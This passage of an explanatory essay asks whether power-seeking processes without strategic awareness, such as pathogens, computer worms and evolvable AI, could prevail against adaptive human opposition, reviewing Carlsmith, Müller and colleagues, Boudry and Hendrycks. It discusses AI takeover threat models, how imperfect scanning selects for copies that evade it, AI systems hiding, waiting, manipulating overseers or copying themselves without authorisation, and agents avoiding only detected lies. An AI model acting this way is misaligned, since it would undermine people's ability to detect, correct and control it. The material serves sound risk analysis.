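# Can power-seeking without strategic awareness prevail against adaptive human opposition?

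## What the question asks, and what would count as prevailing

Bacteria can spread through a hospital, and a worm through a computer network, without any understanding of power or of the people who might resist them. Markets can similarly reward practices that none of their members wanted. People study such threats and change their defences. Whether a process without understanding could still defeat people who adapt in this way is a question in biology and computer security, and recently a disputed one in artificial intelligence (AI).

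A bacterium that survives a drug, a Go program that beats a champion, and a general who plans a campaign differ in whether they plan and what they plan about. The bacterium happens to carry a trait that blunts the drug, its competitors die, and its descendants fill the space they left. The Go program plans by searching through possible moves and picking the ones that lead towards a win, but what it gains is confined to the game, and nothing in it represents money, machines or allies. The general plans about such things, including supplies, territory and what the enemy will do when the news arrives. Only the general is strategically aware, although the general and the bacterium's lineage both seek power in a loose sense of the phrase.

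### Power-seeking and awareness

In that loose sense, power-seeking is behaviour that tends to gain or keep resources, copies, access or influence, whether or not anything intends it. Most writers on AI use the word more narrowly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes power to be roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, and reserves "power-seeking" for a system's active efforts to get or hold it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, groups self-preservation, resources, information and open options under the same heading, and he too starts from agents that have goals and choose the best means to them. If the word has that meaning, a bacterium cannot seek power, and the definition alone settles the question about blind processes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closer to the broader usage.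 Its example is a system that runs a supply chain and acquires resources and options because they help with the deliveries, without needing to "want" power in any human sense.

Carlsmith calls a planner strategically aware if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world. He offers two test questions for a system to answer about itself: what would happen if it got more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to keep people from switching it off. A strategically aware system could answer these about as well as a person can, and would use the same knowledge in making its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, isn't strategically aware because its models cover only the game of Go. A present-day chatbot can answer both questions fluently, but it is strategically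 aware only if the answers also guide what it does.

Carlsmith adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees, so "without strategic awareness" has no sharp boundary. He also requires only that a system come close enough to planning with such models that the difference doesn't affect predictions of its behavior. By this standard, a well-honed reflex and a strategic planner may be indistinguishable in familiar conditions. They behave differently when they meet an unfamiliar countermeasure, because only the planner can work out its effects.

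### How a blind process learns

A blind process is selection or optimization that keeps what works without representing power, opponents or the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the conditions for selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in the 1970s: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Philosophers have found counterexamples in edge cases, one of which matters for anything that copies itself quickly. If two variants have the same average number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the faster one will still take over. The conditions apply to any population of replicators, living or not, meaning things that leave copies with the same traits, such as viruses, worms or software agents.

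How can such a process know anything? Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give a small model in which the storage is easy to see. The members of a lineage choose between two actions, a and b. In each generation the environment, which is the same for everyone, takes one of two states: with probability p only those who chose a have offspring, and otherwise only those who chose b do. Every member inherits the same chance f of choosing a. If a successful member has m offspring, the lineage's average growth rate, in logarithms, is

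$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f),$$

which is highest when f equals p. The growth that a lineage loses with any other f is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of odds, information theory's standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

Suppose a succeeds four times in five. A lineage with f = 0.8 then outgrows one with f = 0.5 by about 21% per generation, and if they start at the same size, it is typically about a hundred times larger after 24 generations. The surviving population's habits come to reflect the odds, although no member knows them. If the odds then reverse, so that b succeeds four times in five, the f = 0.8 lineage loses its whole lead in seven or eight generations. Selection fits behaviour to past conditions and corrects it only after losses. Lo and Zhao also show that the correction can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the right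 behaviour are rare at the start.

Gradient-based optimization, the method behind nearly all current AI, is closely related to evolution by mutation and selection, although it involves no reproduction or death. A programmer defines a loss, a number that measures how badly a neural network performs. An algorithm works out which small change to each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would lower the loss fastest, makes the change, and repeats. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the connection for a single network whose weights receive small random mutations. Their rule always keeps a mutation that lowers the loss, and keeps a harmful one with a probability that shrinks as the harm grows. In the limit of very small mutations, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with random noise added.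 The result is exact only in that limit, and it does not extend to elaborate schemes in which whole populations of networks communicate. In both methods, the weights end up holding information about the training data, much as f came to hold p, and each step responds only to the current loss.

Training of this kind can produce power-seeking that nobody asked for. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even learned to lock up ramps they had no direct use for, because seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. Carlsmith leaves open how much planning the networks did, but any planning was limited to the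 simulation.

In the abstract of *Evolvable AI*, as it appears in The Living Library, Viktor Müller, Eörs Szathmáry and Luc Steels distinguish two settings for AI evolution. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, open environments determine what leaves copies. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026), Boudry points out that both settings satisfy Lewontin's conditions for evolution. His example of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs compete for memory and processing time, and in which parasites appeared. For breeding, he cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code but reproduce mainly according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. The fact that AI evolves therefore does not by itself show whether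 people have lost control of the process.

### Three degrees of success

Adaptive opposition means people and institutions that detect a threat, model it, and change their defences as it changes. A hospital is an adaptive opponent of bacteria if it tests samples, notices when an antibiotic has stopped working and switches drugs, whereas a fixed dose of an antibiotic is only an obstacle. The bacteria can still become resistant to the new drug.

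The least demanding standard for prevailing against adaptive human opposition is an outbreak, which means spreading widely before people respond effectively. The virus that causes COVID-19 did this within months.

Persistence, meaning surviving a sustained response, is a stricter standard. Computer viruses and worms, as Boudry notes, have been in the wild since the 1980s, some of them built to mutate, with billions of machines to attack. They are still around despite an entire industry working against them, and the internet still works. Persistence is also common. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, so by this standard nearly every pathogen medicine has fought has prevailed.

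Disempowerment means permanently removing people's ability to respond. No blind process has done this to humanity, so any example has to come from another species. Late in the Pleistocene, human hunters drove several kinds of megafauna (very large land animals) to extinction. Boudry treats this as an exception to the rule that predators rarely wipe out their prey, and he attributes it to the mismatch between a clever, tool-using species and large, dumb animals. The case fits poorly with the expectation that a blind process would win, because the side with foresight won. But it isn't clean evidence that winning requires foresight. The hunters planned their hunts, but it is hard to believe that any of them planned an extinction.

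Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these standards. Boudry quotes an argument from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that any attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to evade control unless it is completely effective. If that is right, it supports persistence. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, however, Szathmáry warns of a transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". That is disempowerment, and persistence does not establish it without a further argument. Resistant bacteria, for example, have evaded antibiotics for decades without disempowering humans.

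Sceptics can also infer too much from their evidence. Decades of computer worms without a collapse are decent evidence that familiar kinds of worm do not disempower anybody, but much weaker evidence about how bad a single outbreak of something new could be. Boudry, himself a sceptic, concedes that AI systems reproducing freely in the wild would probably be very hard to eradicate. He and his opponents are therefore closer on persistence than the tone of their exchange suggests. They disagree mainly about how near such an escape is and whether it could end in disempowerment.

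The same slide appears in arguments about agents that do plan. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that intelligent agents will tend to pursue things like money and influence from the far stronger claim that they will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that he hopes to be paid every month, but that very few people rob banks and fewer still want to rule the world. He is addressing a claim about motives, and a blind process has none, but in both cases the step from gaining some power to gaining all of it needs an argument.

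### What opposition needs

People can defeat a process only if they oppose it, and alarm alone is not enough for that because they also have to detect that something is spreading. This is hard with evolving software. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable before they can control its copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that evaluators will inevitably judge complex evolving systems by their outward behaviour, which limits what they can learn about rare catastrophic failures.

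Detection achieves little without attribution. Doctors may see deaths rising without knowing which strain is responsible, and engineers may see stolen computing time without knowing which program is taking it or where its copies are. Someone who is able to act must also have a motive. The owner of an infected computer may hardly notice that it is attacking strangers, and has little reason to clean it. Finally, responders must coordinate, because one country's quarantine does little if its neighbours keep the roads open.

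Finally, the means of opposition range from a vaccine or a software patch to a power cut and, at the extreme, military force. Force works best on a target in a specific location. An air force can destroy a data centre, but it can do very little about a virus carried by the people it is supposed to protect, or about a market in which they earn their living.

Opposition needs all five, which is a demanding condition. If people had an independent four-in-five chance of managing each one, they would manage all five about one time in three. In practice the chances are far from independent. A sudden, visible disaster makes detection easy, supplies a motive and helps with coordination, while slow, diffuse harm may do none of these. Together the five also take time, which makes up most of the response delay, the period from the start of the spread until an effective countermeasure acts.

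Strategic awareness would also matter here. A general who knew this list would attack each item on it by hiding the army, blaming a third party, bribing the officials, splitting the alliance and bombing the airfields. A process without strategic awareness does such things only by accident, or because variants that happened to do them left more copies.

### Four views

There are four main answers to whether that is enough to save the people on the other side. Carlsmith's argument implies that people would notice and correct harm from systems that are not trying to keep power, because such systems do not resist correction. Müller and colleagues hold that imperfect control selects for variants that escape it. Boudry expects an arms race in which each side keeps adapting and neither wins permanently. The fourth answer is that people may never mount any opposition, because they profit from the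 process or depend on it.

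## The view that unaware power-seeking is noticed and corrected

Carlsmith begins his case for this view with accidents. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can be enormous, but it is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread, and it doesn't adapt to clean-up efforts. An agent that wanted power for some purpose of its own would work against those efforts. Carlsmith thinks this difference sets his worry about AI apart from worries about other technologies.

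Carlsmith illustrates passive failure with an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends power only to town A during certain storms, which could seriously harm town B. But the system does not hack into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resist when engineers take away its control of the grid. He finds it much harder to see how people could fail to notice and contain a problem like this before it reached an existential scale, by which he mainly means the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone.

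### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning looks like this:

1. A system that does not seek power can do only about as much harm as the power it already has allows.
2. When people try to stop such a system, it does not try to keep its power.
3. If nothing resists them, people will notice the harm and correct it before it becomes existential.
4. So harm from systems that do not seek power is unlikely to become existential.

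Carlsmith hedges more than this list does, because he is explaining where he will direct his attention and does not claim a proof. To get from here to pathogens, worms or evolving software, one more premise is necessary, and he never argues for it:

5. A process that gains power without strategic awareness is, for these purposes, like a system that does not seek power.

Premise 1 holds for the grid because the grid has one controller with a fixed reach, but the premise fails for anything that copies itself. A program whose copies double in number exceeds a billion copies after thirty doublings, even if each copy controls only the machine it runs on.

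Premise 2 is true by definition of a system that seeks no power. For a replicator, it is true of each individual but can be false of the population, because the resistant members survive treatment. Müller and colleagues base their whole case on this effect.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a claim about people. The best evidence against it is elsewhere in Carlsmith's own report, in his discussion of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He uses this history to warn that people may not react in time to strategically aware AI. But it also shows that people have failed to correct a problem they noticed long ago, even though carbon dioxide has no awareness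 and does not resist them.

A defender could reply that climate change has not disempowered humanity, and that people fail to stop it because they profit from burning fuel. Both points are fair, but the second changes the premise to something like "people will correct the harm if nothing resists them and they want it to stop". Knowing that a threat is passive does not establish how often people will want to stop it.

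### Pathogens, worms and grey goo

Carlsmith explicitly compares systems that seek no power with agents that seek it knowingly. A virus belongs to neither group. He acknowledges such cases in footnote 16, granting that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imaginary swarms of tiny machines that turn everything into copies of themselves) are a closer analogy than contamination. He adds only that "these, too, lack the relevant type of agency and intelligence".

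Everyone rightly agrees that a virus has no plans, but that doesn't settle premise 5. The dispute is over whether having no plans makes a virus correctable, and the footnote contains no argument about that.

In one of two later footnotes on this subject, Carlsmith sketches a case for expecting power-seeking that doesn't refer to beliefs or plans. Suppose a system reliably brings about some type of outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances. If its behaviour carries over to a new circumstance, and gaining power there would bring about the same outcome, then we should expect it to gain power there. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible for systems that training has optimized across enough circumstances, but weaker if the training also penalized visible power-seeking. The condition that behaviour carries over is hard for an unaware process to meet. A computer worm's behaviour carries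 over to computers that resemble those it has already infected, but there is no reason to expect it to carry over to dealing with regulators.

The other footnote lists catastrophes that his main argument leaves out, including power-seeking by systems that lack advanced capability, planning or strategic awareness. From his main argument, he estimates about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points in total for all the power-seeking scenarios that do not fit its premises, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". (In 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.) Unaware power-seekers account for only some of those one or two points, so he thinks the risk from them is small but does not rule it out.

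Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), is narrower still, counting an AI as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. He concedes that a takeover might start with smaller aims, such as more resources or better odds of survival, but he expects the AIs to aim at takeover directly at some point. Lineages of bacteria gain both resources and better odds of survival without aiming at either, and the definition does not address whether AIs could also complete a takeover without aiming at it.

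Another point in the essay cuts against Carlsmith's view of blind processes. Awareness gives a planner better methods, but it also gives it reasons not to attempt a takeover. The planner may do well enough without one, refuse some of the necessary steps, or fear the consequences of failure. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants to make a single paperclip. Even a 1% risk that people would destroy its paperclip in response would make trying to take over the world much less attractive. None of this restrains a virus. Nobody can deter it or buy it off, and a lineage that fails in a million hosts carries on in the next one.

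### Correction and warning shots

The same recklessness gives people a chance to intervene. Carlsmith uses the word "correction" for cases where people notice an AI's unintended power-seeking and prevent it. In an easy case, a laboratory sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. He expects weaker systems to be easier to correct. He also expects them to misbehave more often where people can correct them, because they are worse at anticipating correction. He calls such incidents warning shots.

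Suppose that each theft of computing time carries an independent 5% chance that somebody notices. A program that steals at every opportunity, a hundred times in all, has about a 0.6% chance of never being noticed. A program that can anticipate which owners would notice can steal only from the others, and may never give a warning. Carlsmith applies the term only to systems that are weak but strategically aware. His reasoning should apply more strongly to systems without that awareness, as long as the chance of detection is the same.

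He hopes that warning shots would prompt a wider reaction, including product recalls, new laws and international agreements, so that people could still contain failures even if they grew more severe for a while. As precedents, he cites the retreat from nuclear power after well-known accidents, the spread of nuclear weapons to fewer countries than he would have predicted in 1950, and the general refusal to clone humans. These are encouraging, but in all three cases people only had to refrain from doing something, which would not stop a replicator that is already loose.

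His probabilities suggest that he is fairly hopeful about containing even aware opponents. If AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, he gives a 40% chance that this goes on to disempower nearly everyone, and so a 60% chance that people contain it. People ought to have better odds against opponents with equal capabilities and no strategy.

Still, he gives three reasons why warnings may not be enough. More strategic systems will produce fewer warnings because they can forecast which attempts would fail, recognizing a problem is different from solving it, and some developers will press on regardless, for profit or to keep up with rivals. Only the first reason depends on awareness. As an example of a bad solution, he describes a developer who penalizes a system for lying and thereby teaches it to avoid only the lies that people detect. This can happen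 even if the system does not understand its overseers, because only detected lies are penalized.

Carlsmith concedes that an AI which had hacked into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them "might be quite difficult to eradicate". Later he imagines so many back-ups that people could not destroy them all without shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. These copies are hard to eliminate because they are numerous and nobody knows where they are, which can be equally true of copies that understand nothing. His account therefore implies that an unaware program could persist if it spread well enough.

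It is less clear what a blind replicator would do next. Carlsmith regards sharing the world with uncorrectable AI systems as dire and probably unstable, because a system with long-term goals would keep trying to increase its power. A blind replicator has no such goals, so it might just persist as a nuisance, as old computer worms have. This possibility is a better defence of Carlsmith's conclusion than the one in his footnote.

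### Does fighting back need a model of the defenders?

The most important further support for Carlsmith's view comes from the methods that power-seeking requires. A worm could use some that he lists, such as getting more computing power. Others depend on what people believe and fear, such as operating behind a shell company, impersonating humans, blackmail, and sowing mistrust so that institutions cannot coordinate. He also describes AI systems that behave well for years after their release because an open move is not yet worth the risk, then act once other failures have weakened civilization. All this amounts to hiding, choosing the moment, and striking where the defence is weak, and it is hard to see how anything could do these well without a model of the defenders.

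*AI Awareness* (2025) similarly argues that awareness worsens the risk of losing control because the AI can plan around the controls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who proposes that a system would successfully adapt to human opposition must explain why it would have the abilities to do so. It adds, however, that an error can have large consequences without any planning against people.

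Developers have relied on a related assumption. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, based on the claim that its AI could not scheme against its overseers. One premise was that a misaligned AI would need at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the sources behind this premise show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. The reviewers also found no worked examples or empirical evidence for another premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026),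 a safety case that makes the same claim about awareness also lists the obvious objection, that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm.

The objection rests on more than accidents, because evolution produces hiding and waiting in things that have no model of anyone. Carlsmith himself mentions a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which agents evolved among predators and could hide from them in trees. Selection gave the agents such a strong attraction to trees that, once past the age of reproduction, they would starve rather than leave. (He takes this from a book by Brian Christian and had not looked into the experiments.) The agents hid effectively, but they kept hiding even when it killed them, which a planner would have avoided.

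OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are a less clear example. Carlsmith notes that in a second environment, the seekers learned to ride around on boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them. The agents learned these moves by trial and error, but their networks may have come to represent their opponents in the process. Those opponents were also other programs, which could not change the rules of the game.

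Viruses provide the best evidence against this view, because they can evade and weaken immune defences without having a model of anything. The chickenpox virus lies dormant in nerve cells and can return decades later as shingles, typically when age or illness has weakened the immune system. HIV infects the cells that coordinate the immune response and leaves inactive copies of its genes in long-lived cells, where drugs do not remove them.

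So a process without a model of its defenders can do all three. But the ancestors of these viruses evolved against immune systems over an immense number of generations, and their adaptations fit that opponent. Against a new opponent, a process without such a model has to rely on luck or on another round of losses. HIV was lucky for a long time, because infected people can feel well for years, and the virus had been spreading among humans for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981. After a blood test became available in 1985, the lack of symptoms hid the infection only from people who weren't tested.

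## The view that imperfect control breeds what escapes it

A virus has no foresight, but it can still adapt to a new opponent even if most of its copies die, as long as the few survivors are harder to kill. Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, who study evolution, and Luc Steels, an AI researcher, argue that software could come to adapt in the same way. Their paper, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Major transitions are rare reorganizations of life, such as the step from single cells to multicellular bodies.

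### When AI becomes evolvable

The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, calls AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. An AI model can leave offspring without copying itself, because people may reuse it, merge it with another model, or fine-tune it (train it further on new data), and each of these passes on some of its traits.

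In a letter to PNAS in July 2026, Rana and Singh turned the idea into five questions about a system. Can it start new copies or instances? Does anything that shapes its behaviour, such as prompts, memories, tools or code, carry over from one version to the next? Does anything alter those inherited parts? Do rewards, sales or mere survival decide which versions continue? Can the system reach the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented cloud computers? They mention a recent agent that refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a single unbroken run. When such an agent runs alone, it has inheritance and variation but no rivals, so selection cannot act on it.

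According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the PNAS paper describes limits that AI has not yet passed: self-improvement is still confined to test environments, known agents cannot fully self-replicate, and people provide all the maintenance. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without authorization, though they added that evolution had not produced that ability.

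Breeding programs by selection, on the other hand, is routine. In a project called AutoML-Zero, researchers started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. They chose the measure of success, but programs in the simulated ecosystem Tierra evolved without one. Some became parasites that saved computation by using their neighbours' code to copy themselves. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs evolved too, and cheats invaded them. Tierra is good evidence that selection can find such tactics without anyone designing them, but the victims were other small programs, which, unlike people, could not switch the computer off.

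Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think real AI development could shift from breeding towards an ecosystem because different people select at different stages. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they suggest that a company may select for docility, while platforms at later stages select for engagement or for evading filters, and attackers select for offensive capability. Boudry regards this as a case of many breeders rather than none.

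Proponents of this view also think that breeding itself could go wrong, because developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape their control. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helped the organism escape the farmer.

### Danger before human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think a more critical milestone may be AI complex enough to evolve further complexity, which could come earlier. Their example of harm without intelligence is the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread, although they are far more intelligent than a virus. Rabies shows that manipulation doesn't require understanding, but it kills one host at a time, and dog vaccination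 controls it in much of the world.

Cyanobacteria are a better example for anyone worried about disempowerment. They released oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis and, over time, made much of the planet hostile to the organisms already living there. They had no representation of a rival or a conquest. They also faced no opposition in the sense that matters here, since the older microbes could not study the oxygen and shut off its source.

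*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes a more general argument. It says that AI and humanity draw on common resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to survive. A replicator that used a millionth of the world's computing power would need only twenty doublings to use all of it. But people would have to fail to stop it through all twenty, including the last few, when it would be taking computers they were trying to use. It would also depend on those people to repair the machines and supply the electricity. Selection has no foresight, so this dependence might not stop a replicator from ruining its hosts, but the replicator would then stop running too.

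### How a filter breeds what it misses

The paper's central claim is that imperfect containment of anything that evolves is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". The measure removes the copies it catches, so a higher proportion of the survivors are good at avoiding it, and the survivors produce the next generation. After enough rounds, the measure cannot catch most of the population.

In an invented example, a million copies of a program are loose, and ten of them carry a change that makes them harder to detect. A weekly scan removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The survivors multiply tenfold before the next scan.

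| Weeks of scanning | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,990 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 99,999 | 50 | 100,049 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 | 10,250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| 4 | 100 | 6,250 | 6,350 |
| 8 | 0 | 3,906,250 | 3,906,250 |

For three weeks the defenders seem to be winning easily, as the number of copies falls by more than 99%. By then most of the remaining copies are evasive, and in the eighth week the number passes its starting point, even though no copy has learned anything about scanners.

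Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make an exception only for control that is "100% efficient", which is too strict. Smallpox died out although vaccination never reached everyone. If each survivor's numbers multiply by R between scans and a scan removes a share c of a variant, that variant grows only if R(1 − c) is greater than 1. In the example R is ten, so the defenders need to remove just over 90% of the evasive copies. If a scan caught 95% of the evasive copies and 99% of the ordinary ones, selection would still favour the evasive copies, but their numbers would halve every week until none were left.

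### What the mechanism needs

First, the copies must differ in how well they evade control, and their descendants must inherit the difference. If some copies survive only because their computers were off on the day of the scan, their descendants are no harder to catch. In the example, a population without the evasive ten would shrink tenfold every week and be gone in six or seven weeks. Software is also easy to copy exactly. If a worm makes perfect copies of itself, selection has no variation to act on unless the worm's author releases new versions or designs it to mutate.

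Escape also requires enough copies. Suppose that defenders are driving a program to extinction, and that one in ten million new copies happens to carry a change that would save it. If the program makes a million more copies before it dies out, its chance of rescue is about one in ten. If it makes a billion, about a hundred will carry the change, and the program will almost certainly survive. Responding early, while there are few copies, therefore helps prevent adaptation as well as damage.

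The third assumption is that a path of small improvements leads to escape. Suppose that evading a scanner takes two changes, that each occurs in one copy in ten million, and that either alone cripples the program. A copy then needs both at once, and the chance that any of a billion copies has both is about one in 100,000. If the first change instead helps a little by itself, the copies that have it multiply, and the second becomes easy to find. Without such a path, a defence that is far from perfect can last a long time. Defenders rarely know in advance whether one exists, so they have good reason to take the argument seriously even where its assumptions are uncertain.

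Even when all three assumptions hold, the filter selects only for the ability to get past it. If people remove programs that cause noticeable harm, a program can survive by hiding the harm or by causing less of it. A program that takes 1% of a computer's capacity may outlast one that takes 90%. It is hard to say in general whether hiding harm or reducing it will work better, because that depends on what attracts the defenders' attention and on how much a replicator gains from the harm it does.

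### Why software might evolve faster

An animal can't put what it learns into its genes, so a doctor's children have to learn medicine from the beginning. An AI system can store what it learns in a file or in adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, and its copies can start with them. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. It makes a big difference to a process without foresight, because a lineage can adapt through what one copy learns from a narrow escape, as well as through the loss of other copies.

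Digital lineages could also take working functions from public code, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from distantly related bacteria and cancers reuse developmental programs already in the body's genome. Borrowing makes a path of small improvements less necessary, since a lineage can acquire in one step what another lineage or a human programmer built in many.

Language models could then propose the changes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) contrasts this with biology, where mutation is random and evolution has to wait for a useful one. If one in ten million random edits improved a program, and one in a thousand edits by a language model did, a thousand copies with one model edit each would yield about as many improvements as ten million copies with one random edit each. These rates are invented, but a gap of roughly that size is plausible because most random edits break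 a program.

Faster copying and better proposals do not increase how often a defence selects among variants. If a defence scans once a week, selection gets 52 chances a year to favour variants that survive it, whether the program copies itself every hour or every second. Faster copying does mean that more variants face each scan. The weekly limit disappears if a program can test itself against its own copy of the scanner.

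### Is a language model's proposal still blind?

Whether a process is blind when a language model proposes the changes depends on what the model represents as it makes the proposal. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes each new version of a coding agent. The model knows a great deal about programming, so its variation is far from random, but it need not represent power or opponents to fix a bug. Its foresight can be confined to the task, like the Go program's planning. Such a process is still blind in the sense that matters here, though much more efficient than mutation.

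Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also suggest a stronger possibility, that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, and then find the code. To do that well, it would have to work out what threatens its survival, including people who want to delete it. A model that chose its own upgrades this way would pass Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness. Selection would still determine which versions survived, but the lineage as a whole would no longer be an example of winning without strategic awareness.

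Some cases fall in between. A program might send a language model a list of the program's deleted versions and ask for a different one. Nobody has mentioned a scanner, but the model may infer from the pattern of deletions that one exists and design around it.

So the most alarming estimates of speed come from the version of the argument that no longer assumes the process is blind. Someone who wants to show that an unaware process could beat people can rely only on inheritance of acquired traits, borrowed code and a proposer that can write code but has no information about its opponents, though these are still considerably greater advantages than a virus has.

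### Firms and armies as the selecting force

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues for an earlier form of the view, in which competition among corporations and militaries subjects AIs to natural selection even if none is loose on the internet. Its first premise is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures and leaves rivals to decide which systems survive. Its second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning that systems spread their own kind with little regard for humans. If both are right, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

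Hendrycks describes how this could happen gradually. A company's AI writes advertisements for a year without needing correction, so the company stops checking its work and gives it vaguer instructions. Later it gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to delegate lose ground to competitors that delegate. Some firms also replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects agents with the weaker constraint to do better in general, since they have every option the others have and some additional ones.

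Extra options help an agent only if using them is profitable, and fines can make them unprofitable. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a firm $1 million and that regulators catch one violation in five. With a fine of $6 million, the average penalty is $1.2 million, so the average violation loses money. But if an agent hides its violations so well that regulators catch only one in fifty, its average penalty is $120,000, and breaking the rule is profitable again. Under this fine, careless criminals do worse than law-abiding agents, but skilled criminals do better than both. This is the same effect as with the scanner, although here no program has copied itself.

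Hendrycks expects AIs to evolve quickly because software is easy to edit. He imagines AI designs changing hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of generations within a human lifetime. Those rates can't apply to the market he describes while people choose the agents, because a firm has to try agents and see their results before it can prefer one to another, and a fine may take years to arrive. The rates would become relevant if AIs took over the development of new AIs, which happens next in his story.

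The process Hendrycks describes is arguably only partly blind. No firm intends the overall result of the competition, but his agents come to understand human psychology, manipulate their overseers and make themselves hard to remove from power grids and financial systems. By then they seem strategically aware. His paper is better read as an account of how blind selection could produce aware power-seekers than as a claim that unaware ones would win.

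### Controlling reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think any gap in control favors AI systems that escape it, so they want to prevent this selection from starting. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control. In practice, this would require human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, and a review of the adapters and merged models that pass traits from one version to another. They would also test routinely for deception, so that deceptive variants fare worse.

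Controlling reproduction has an advantage over hunting down copies later. If a system cannot copy itself, there are no generations, and failed attempts to escape do not accumulate into better ones. But the remedy the three propose requires centralized control, which they say is missing. They object that the idea that AI is safely domesticated presumes such control, although anyone can easily copy and modify a model whose weights are public.

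Absolute control may also be more than the danger requires. If people remove escaped copies quickly enough that each leaves, on average, only half a copy behind, then one escape produces an average of two copies in total, including the first. A population that small is unlikely to hit on an adaptation by chance. Absolute control would be safer, but a government that cannot achieve it need not conclude that partial control is useless or counterproductive.

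Rana and Singh accept the argument and suggest rules that regulators could enforce. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records listing the prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges that went into each version. They could release a system only if it met fixed conditions. For example, it could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, people would have to be able to revoke each variant, and it would have to pass shutdown tests under conditions unlike those of its training.

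These rules would be useful, and lineage records would help investigators trace an escaped agent to its source. But the letter calls for measurable thresholds and gives no quantities, and its conditions are mostly prohibitions. An obvious quantity to measure would be the average number of working copies a variant leaves before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists estimate a similar number for diseases, usually from outbreak data.

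## The view that the contest goes on with no final winner

Control of reproduction is also the usual test of whether animals are domesticated. A population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and feral if the animals have escaped and breed as they please. Most house cats roam unsupervised and choose their own mates, so by this test they are only partly domesticated.

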